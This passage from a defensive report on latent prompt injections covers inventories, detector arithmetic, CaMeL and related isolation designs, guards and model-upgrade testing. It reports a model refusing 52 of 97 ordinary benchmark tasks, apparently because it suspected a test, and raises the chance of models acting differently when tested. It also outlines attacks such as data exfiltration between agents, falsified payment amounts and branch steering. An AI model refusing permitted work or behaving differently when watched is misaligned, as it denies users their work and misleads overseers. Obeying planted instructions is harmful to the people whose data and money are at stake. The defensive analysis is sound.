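In *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, Näther and Hirsch (2026) tested their own scanner on a collection with 197 known uses of cryptography. It found 130 of them, or 66%. Many of the misses were differences in counting, such as several uses of one object that the scanner reported once. Excluding those differences, it found 84%. On the part of the collection written in the Go programming language, it found 89%, while an existing tool, CBOMkit, found 54%. Näther and Hirsch also designed the test,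 which may have favoured their scanner.

They also scanned ten working services. The scanner went through 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic components, 52 of them candidates for post-quantum replacement. It found everything the researchers had listed by hand, but their list was not exhaustive. Only about 30% of its warnings about weak cryptography needed action. The scanner could not distinguish an outdated function that protected a password from one that labelled a temporary file, so a person had to check.

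### A list of what models read

This guidance was written for encryption, and applying it to planted text is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. Instead of finding every use of encryption, an organisation would find every route by which outside material reaches a model. Some routes may be hard to spot, because purchased software can contain AI features that the buyer has never examined.

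| Route | Typical material | When a new model might read old material |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Pages and screenshots | When an agent next visits the page |
| Email | Messages and attachments | When an agent searches an old mailbox |
| Uploaded files | CVs, invoices and scans | When someone processes the file again |
| Image archives | Photographs and scanned records | When the organisation captions or searches the archive again |
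| Search indexes | Passages taken from documents | When someone rebuilds the index from the originals |
| Agent memory | Notes saved from earlier tasks | Whenever the agent loads its notes |
| Training sets | Text, images and captions | When a developer trains a model or rewrites the captions |

Search indexes and agent memory can be misleading because they often contain a model's transcript or summary instead of the original. Installing a better model doesn't change an existing index of transcribed scans, but if someone uses that model to rebuild the index from the scans, a line the previous model missed can enter it as ordinary text. The same can happen when captions are rewritten. If an agent copies a sentence from a web page into its notes without recording the source, a later model may treat the sentence as the agent's own conclusion.

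The organisation would record the same few facts for each route or batch of files. The entries below describe an invented archive of scanned invoices.

| Field | Example | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sent by suppliers | Shows who could have planted text |
| Date received | March 2024 | Helps trace other items from the same source and period |
| Original file | Kept, at 2480 × 3508 pixels | Allows a better model to read it again |
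| Preprocessing | Shrunk to 1086 × 1536 pixels | Shows how much detail the model received |
| Last read by | Model version and date | Shows whether the last check is out of date |
| Authority | Can approve payments up to $5,000 | Shows how much damage an obeyed instruction could do |

The preprocessing entry should give the image size, not just the name of a setting, because a supplier can change what a setting does. If the organisation kept only a shrunken copy, any text that the shrinking destroyed is no longer a danger, but the organisation also can't recover it.

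An organisation can't list every web page that an agent might visit, so it would describe the route by which web content reaches the agent and log the pages the agent opens. Software could fill in most of the fields for stored files, but a person would probably have to work out what each system can do, especially if several teams have connected tools to it.

An organisation should also list the outside firms whose AI systems handle its files, and the model each firm uses. In *PMMP*, von Nethen, Wiesmaier and colleagues (2023) similarly advise anyone migrating to new encryption to list their communication partners and the algorithms those partners can use.

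The finished list would help an attacker, since it shows which systems can act and what nobody has checked. Young told agencies to identify their systems by code and leave out names that would reveal a system's function or location. A content inventory needs similar care.

### Start with authority

An organisation should choose which systems to examine first by their authority to act, which is the easiest of the four conditions for harm to establish in advance. It is hard to forecast when a model will be able to read a hidden instruction, and whether it obeys has to be tested again for each new model. But an organisation decides what its own systems are allowed to do, so it can look that up today.

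Ranking systems by the amount of material they read could give the wrong order. Suppose an archive contains 10 planted images, and a model that can only write captions reads them. A mailbox contains one planted attachment, and an agent that can make payments reads it. If each planted item has a 1% chance of working, and the loss is $50 for a bad caption and $100,000 for a false payment, the expected losses are

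archive: 10 × 0.01 × $50 = $5

mailbox: 1 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

The mailbox does 200 times as much harm, although it has a tenth as many planted items. These figures are invented, but differences in authority can easily be this large.

The inventory should also record where each system's output goes, because a system's own tools don't always show its full authority. The captioning model has no tools, but if an agent that can make payments later searches the captions, an instruction copied into a caption can reach that agent. The authority entry also needs updating whenever someone connects a new tool, even if the model and files stay the same.

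### Why a clean result expires

A search for known phrases, like the one in the largest web survey, works well on text because a computer can compare the characters exactly. Some tools for finding cryptography work similarly, including one described in *Cryptoscope* (2025) that searches code for keywords such as "RSA". These searches miss unfamiliar wording, but anyone can add a phrase and run them again.

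A phrase search of an image covers only the words that software managed to transcribe, however good the list of phrases is. A clean result means only that the search found no suspicious text in what that software could read on that date.

An inventory should therefore distinguish between images in which a tool read harmless text, images in which it found no text, and images that seem to contain text it couldn't transcribe. The organisation should recheck the last group first when a better model becomes available. Classifiers like those in the Squint Text study might help identify these images.

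Antivirus software has a similar problem. Much of it compares files with a database of known malicious code. When researchers add newly identified malware to the database, an unchanged file that passed last week's scan can fail this week's. Checking files only when they arrive would miss such a file.

Unlike malware, which may do damage before anyone recognises it, a latent injection can't affect an organisation's systems until one of them can read it. The organisation can therefore recheck its stored material before it puts a new model into service. It could have the new model transcribe the images, without access to any tools, and then examine any words that are missing from the old transcripts. This comparison could still miss injections, because the new model might obey a planted instruction to leave something out.

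Rechecking everything can be expensive. Gemini 3 uses 1,120 tokens per image by default, so a million images would use 1.12 billion tokens. Reading them at a lower resolution would cost less but could miss small print that the new model will later read at full size.

A good inventory can reduce the number of checks, because an item needs another check only if the current combination of model and preprocessing has not yet read it. Suppose a supplier raises its limit on image size but changes nothing else, and 600,000 of the million images were already below the old limit. The model receives those images as before, so only the other 400,000 need another check. If the model itself has changed, all million do.

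### A thousand false alarms

Planted instructions are probably rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the million images contain planted instructions, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The numbers are invented, although 10 in a million is close to the web survey's rate of about 8 affected pages per million. On average, the scan gives

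true finds: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are real: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flags are wrong because there are about 100,000 harmless images for every planted one. About 30% of Näther and Hirsch's warnings were useful, but they were looking for weaknesses that are far more common.

The detector is still worth using because it greatly reduces the review work. At two minutes per image, a person would need about 33,000 hours to check all one million images, but about 34 hours to check the flagged ones. A person should review the flagged images before any are deleted, because deleting them automatically would destroy about 1,000 legitimate images to remove nine or ten planted ones.

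Reviewers should begin with flagged images that a system with authority to act could read. If such a system could read 5% of the archive, there would be about 50 flags to review, which would take less than two hours. The organisation can keep those images away from the system until someone has reviewed them.

A second detector could reduce the number of reviews. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag only about one harmless image, along with nine of the planted ones. About 90% of the remaining flags would be real. In practice, both detectors would probably misjudge some of the same pictures, such as a screenshot of an article about prompt injection, so the improvement would be smaller.

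Reviewers also need to see the words that the detector found, or they may dismiss a real hidden instruction because they can't read it in the image. Recording each decision and the words reviewed in the inventory saves someone from investigating the same false alarm after the next upgrade. If a later model finds different words in the same image, the image needs a new review.

The 95% catch rate applies only to text that the detector can read. If it cannot read 4 of the 10 planted images, it will catch an average of 5.7, which is 95% of the other six. The four it cannot read will pass as clean, so reviewing the flagged images, however carefully, will not find them.

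## Which defences hold whatever a future model can read?

Defences that limit what an AI system can do keep working when its model can read more, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the hidden text. Trained resistance, filters and changes to images all depend on what some model can read or recognise. Even under strict limits on action, a model that reads planted text can still give a wrong answer. These limits also make agents less useful. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL, a design of this kind from 2025, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

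### Assuming that the model reads and obeys everything

New models can change how often a system reads and obeys planted text, and nobody can forecast by how much. A defence meant to last should therefore assume that the model reads every hidden instruction and obeys it. With the invented figures used earlier for taking in, reading, obeying and damage, the chance of harm would then be

0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05

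which is 500 times the current model's 0.0001. To bring it back down, the system's owner would have to cut the chance of damage from 0.1 to 0.0002, mainly by taking away authority.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a defence on AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which an agent handles email, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and some of the material it reads contains attackers' instructions. The researchers inserted the harmful tool call themselves, as if the model had already obeyed, and checked whether the surrounding software blocked it. The result depends mainly on that software, so it should still apply if a model that reads better replaces the current one. The protection reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

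David C's December 2025 advice for the National Cyber Security Centre follows similar reasoning. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for the task.

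David C also passes on a rule for least authority, the principle of giving a system only the powers it needs. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's powers. The rule depends only on who sent the email, so it also covers an attachment with text that no current model can make out. But it requires the organisation to know where each item came from.

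### Six ways to build an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
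| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside material | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
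| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside material | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Act from any other material that the model reads |

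The recruiter who scores CVs with a model could use map-reduce, where a separate, isolated model instance reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the applicants from those fields. A hidden instruction in a CV could still inflate that applicant's score, but it couldn't make the system reject everyone else. This limit would hold even if the instruction was in an old scan and only a newer model could read it.

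Restricting the format of an answer limits how far the damage spreads but doesn't make the answer correct. A hidden instruction in a CV, for example, could still raise the applicant's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also raise it by sending a CV that looks especially good, but a recruiter would probably still mind a false score.

The paper works through ten kinds of system, including a booking assistant and a software engineering agent. It discusses the trade-off between security and usefulness in each case but doesn't measure it. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model, so it recommends building agents for specific jobs and combining several patterns.

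### How CaMeL carries out a task

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a scanned invoice from a known supplier. A planning model receives the request, but not the scan, and writes a short program:

```
scan = open_file("invoice")
amount = reader("What is the amount due?", scan)
pay(account_on_file("Supplier A"), amount)
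```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. On the second line, it sends the scan to a quarantined model, which can read untrusted material but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under the name "amount", and the planning model never receives it.

If the scan contains a hidden instruction to send company files to a stranger, the quarantined model may read it and try to follow it. But that model can't send anything, and the program has no line that sends files. The instruction can therefore change only the value of "amount", for example from $400 to $4,000.

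Another layer of defence deals with false values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the organisation's policies. A policy might require a person's approval whenever an amount comes from a scan, or stop the agent from sending private data to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

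*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the language model as a black box, so it works without access to the model's internals. An organisation could therefore give the quarantined model much better vision without changing the list of possible actions. However, hidden text could falsify values more often, because the model would see more of it.

### The cost in completed tasks

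Published results consistently show that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and similar tests, but they differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 30% of ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 61% (59 of 97) and let few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their setup, so CaMeL might be able to do better.

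Policies explain part of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites results for a system with similar rules, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The first system's developers observed that many of the tasks needed data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow.

Isolation lowers task success even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the average success rate by 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before it receives any tool's output, and a more capable model may be better at predicting that output. Better models could therefore lose less performance to isolation,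 as well as being able to read more hidden text.

Some tasks will remain difficult for any planner. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, the steps are in the untrusted document, so the planner can't write them down in advance. An unprotected agent can do this task, but it can also follow instructions planted there.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A line planted in the database made the messaging agent send applicants' details to an outside address.

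As a remedy, the researchers gave agents separate channels for instructions and data. Their interpreter blocks any message in the instruction channel that depends on a tool's output. They tested each arrangement on 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Model | Attacks succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
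| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The extra channel lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5 may have scored zero without protection only because the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

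If a captioning model copies a faint line of text into a caption, the same failure could lead another agent to treat that line as a trusted instruction. The tags that record a value's origin therefore have to be passed along with the value.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Keeping the planner away from outside material is harder when an agent operates a computer, because each click normally depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete set of alternative branches before any model looked at the screen. A quarantined vision model then answered questions such as whether a login page was open, and the interpreter used each answer to choose a branch.

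These plans were much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging about 40 branches compared with fewer than 4. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. The isolated system solved 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) when given five attempts. The 57% figure assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

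Hidden text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can lead the agent down the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, misleading material on the screen made the vision model give false answers, and the agent followed a path that the planner had written for another situation. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking independent models for a second opinion, but some attacks got past each check.

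For screen-based agents, isolation prevents new kinds of action but not the misuse of planned ones. Policies are also harder to write for these agents, because a click at a given point could do almost anything, whereas a policy on payments can refer to an amount and a recipient. An owner could reduce the remaining risk by limiting which accounts and websites the agent can reach.

### Asking a person first

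Human approval can also work when the reviewer can't read the hidden text. If the approval screen shows that the agent is about to pay an unfamiliar account, the reviewer can reject the payment without finding the faint instruction in the invoice.

For this to work, the screen has to show the actual action, not the agent's description of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which nearly every attack had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the final response. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, including at least once against each of the 13 models. Anyone relying on the agent's final response would have missed these attacks.

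Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that many computer commands mean little to a non-expert. Human approval therefore suits rare decisions with clear details, such as a large payment, much better than it suits a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands. Even an attentive reviewer could miss information hidden in an otherwise normal email.

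### Training models to ignore instructions

Training relies on the model itself to treat a planted instruction as data. A developer can show the model many attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This adds no delay and doesn't restrict what the agent can do, but the protection depends on how well the model generalises from its training examples.

OpenAI now trains against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In July 2026, The Hacker News quoted OpenAI as saying that its latest model scored above 97% on several tests of injections in developer tools and browsing.

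TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that, in an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Latent injections are indirect, so the 3.77% figure is more relevant to them.

More training examples don't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may be mostly versions of the same attack. To defend against hidden text, a developer would need examples that vary in legibility as well as wording, including some that the model has only just become able to read.

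The strongest objection to trained resistance and similar defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, ranging from extra wording in the prompt to special training, against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two prompt-based defences that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks failed more than 95% of the time against adaptive ones.

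This objection applies less to text already in place, because its writers couldn't adapt it to a later defence. A fixed set of old attacks may therefore be a fair test for old material, but it is a poor one for text that attackers write for a newly released model.

The main laboratories are still looking for attacks. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a recurring prompt injection competition that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six rounds had taken place by August 2026, and several laboratories were sponsoring a further contest on agents in commercial use. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

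### Filters and better detectors

A guard is a separate classifier that checks material or proposed actions for signs of an attack. *CT0* (2026) compares three guards for the same agent on AgentDojo, using 32 tasks and two fixed attacks.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| The paper's System 1 model | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| The paper's System 2 model | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |
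| Fixed text patterns | 0 of 64 | Not given |

The agent completed ten fewer ordinary tasks with the System 1 guard, but only one fewer with the System 2 guard, which also stopped more attacks. The fixed patterns stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, down from 42 without a guard. These results cover just two attacks, so they can't show how well the guards would work against unfamiliar wording. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase an instruction.

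A guard also can't flag text that it can't read. If an organisation upgrades its agent but keeps its old guard, the agent may be able to read planted text that the guard misses. Suppose the new agent can read six planted images, the old guard can read only one of them, and a guard catches 95% of the planted text it reads. On average, about five images get past the old guard:

6 − (1 × 0.95) = 5.05

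If the guard uses the new model too, it can read all six, and only 0.3 get past:

6 − (6 × 0.95) = 0.3

So models with better perception make better detectors, provided that the guard improves before the agent does. The guard also needs to receive images in the same detail as the agent, including any close-ups. An organisation that chooses a small guard model to save money may find that it misses instructions the agent can read.

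Even a better detector can fail to stop an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that attackers can fool detectors built from machine-learning models, so an instruction that a detector has only just become able to read might also work on the detector itself. Like trained resistance, detectors should help more against old planted text than against new.

### Changing the image before the model reads it

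Some defences alter the input so that a model can read hidden text and report it. For example, adding a smaller second copy of the image helped the untrained Qwen3.5-9B read Squint Text. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* also reports how adding the copy affected other tasks.

| Test | Original image only | With the smaller copy added |
|---|---|---|
| Squint Text | 26.5 | 59.0 |
| AI2D, questions about diagrams | 86.7 | 52.4 |
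| DocVQA, questions about documents | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| OCRBench, general reading, out of 1,000 | 879 | 834 |

The model read more than twice as much hidden text but lost about 34 points on diagrams. An organisation could avoid much of this loss by sending the second copy only to a guard and the original to the working agent. But the method doesn't help every model. When the researchers replaced the original with a copy at one-eighth scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 27.9, while the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra hardly changed.

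Other changes aim to remove text instead of revealing it. An organisation can permanently shrink an image and discard the original, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing the text. But this works only for fine detail, and it also removes legitimate small print.

Turning everything into plain text has a different drawback. When Khodayari and colleagues removed a web page's structure, models obeyed hidden instructions more often. Keeping the structure takes little effort, but it helps only if the model recognises the structure as a warning sign. A transcript of a picture should at least record where each line came from and how it looked.

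### Making encryption easy to replace

Organisations moving to post-quantum encryption face a similar problem, because an algorithm that is secure today may fail later. They therefore try to build systems with cryptographic agility, which NIST's guidance describes as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and protocols while keeping systems secure and running.

In an agile system, programs call a shared component to encrypt files instead of each containing the encryption algorithm. Engineers can then change the component without rewriting every program that uses it. They still have to check that both ends of a connection support the new method and that existing files remain readable.

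Engineers can also migrate in stages. Two systems may at first use an old and a new algorithm together, combined so that an attacker has to break both. Engineers start with a few connections, fix any failures and then extend the change. Eventually they switch off the old algorithm, because an attacker might otherwise push the two systems into using it alone.

An organisation needs the same ability to replace its AI models. If a model turns out to follow planted instructions, the organisation should be able to change the model, its guard or its image settings without rebuilding everything around them. However, this agility also makes upgrades easier. A system that automatically accepts its supplier's newest model could gain a new reading ability before anyone has tested it.

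### Treating a model upgrade as a security change

The following procedure adapts that practice to hidden text, though no published study appears to have tested it. The organisation first fixes the exact version of its model and image software, so that upgrades happen only when someone decides to make them. It then runs the new model, without tools or access to private data, on the stored items that its content inventory marks as due for rechecking, and compares the results with the old model's.

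The comparison should cover actions as well as transcripts. The organisation can give both models the same tasks in a copy of the real system that doesn't send payments or emails. If only the new model tries to contact an address that appears in a scan, a person should examine the scan. The old model can't read the hidden line, so its actions show what an agent would do without reading it.

Most differences will have innocent causes, because a better model often does a task differently. Reviewers can save time by comparing only consequential details, such as who receives a file or how much the agent pays.

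Developers already do something similar before release. OpenAI says it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) that testers had found earlier. Such a regression test shows whether attacks that used to work still do. For latent injections, testers also need to keep attacks that failed, especially when the cause was that the model couldn't read the text.

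After these checks, the organisation can release the model in stages, starting with systems that have little authority. This limits the damage from a mistake but is a poor way to find planted text. If 8 in every million items contain an injection, as in the web survey, a first stage of 2,000 items has about a 1.6% chance of including at least one. The organisation would learn more by adding its own harmless test instructions, some in plain type and some hard to read.

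A model upgrade also needs a rollback plan, which means keeping the old model and its settings available and recording what the new model does. Rolling back stops further harm but doesn't undo damage already done. The old model may also be easier to hijack with text it can read, and its supplier may eventually withdraw it. Removing the new model's tools can be a safer first response than restoring the old model.

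### What an upgrade test misses

Testing stored material can't reveal hidden instructions in text that isn't in the store. An agent may open a web page for the first time the day after the test, or receive an email that someone wrote to target the new model. A saved copy of a page may also differ from what the site sends to an agent.

The new model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran them without an attack. They suspect it associated the benchmark with prompt injection and became cautious. If so, a model that ignores a planted instruction in an obvious test might obey the same instruction during real work. Tests that closely resemble real tasks would reduce this problem, though nobody can be sure that a model treats them as real.

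An instruction may also take effect only with a particular request. A line about bank details might have no effect when a model transcribes an invoice, but change the result when an agent pays it. Testing every stored item with every task would be impractical, so the organisation has to limit testing to the tasks that could do the most harm.

David C recommends logging a system's inputs, outputs and tool calls, partly because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal them. An attacker who planted text years ago makes no such attempts on the organisation's system, so the first sign may be the agent trying to follow the hidden instruction. If the agent isn't allowed to take that action, the blocked call does no damage, and the organisation can use the log to find which item the agent had just read.
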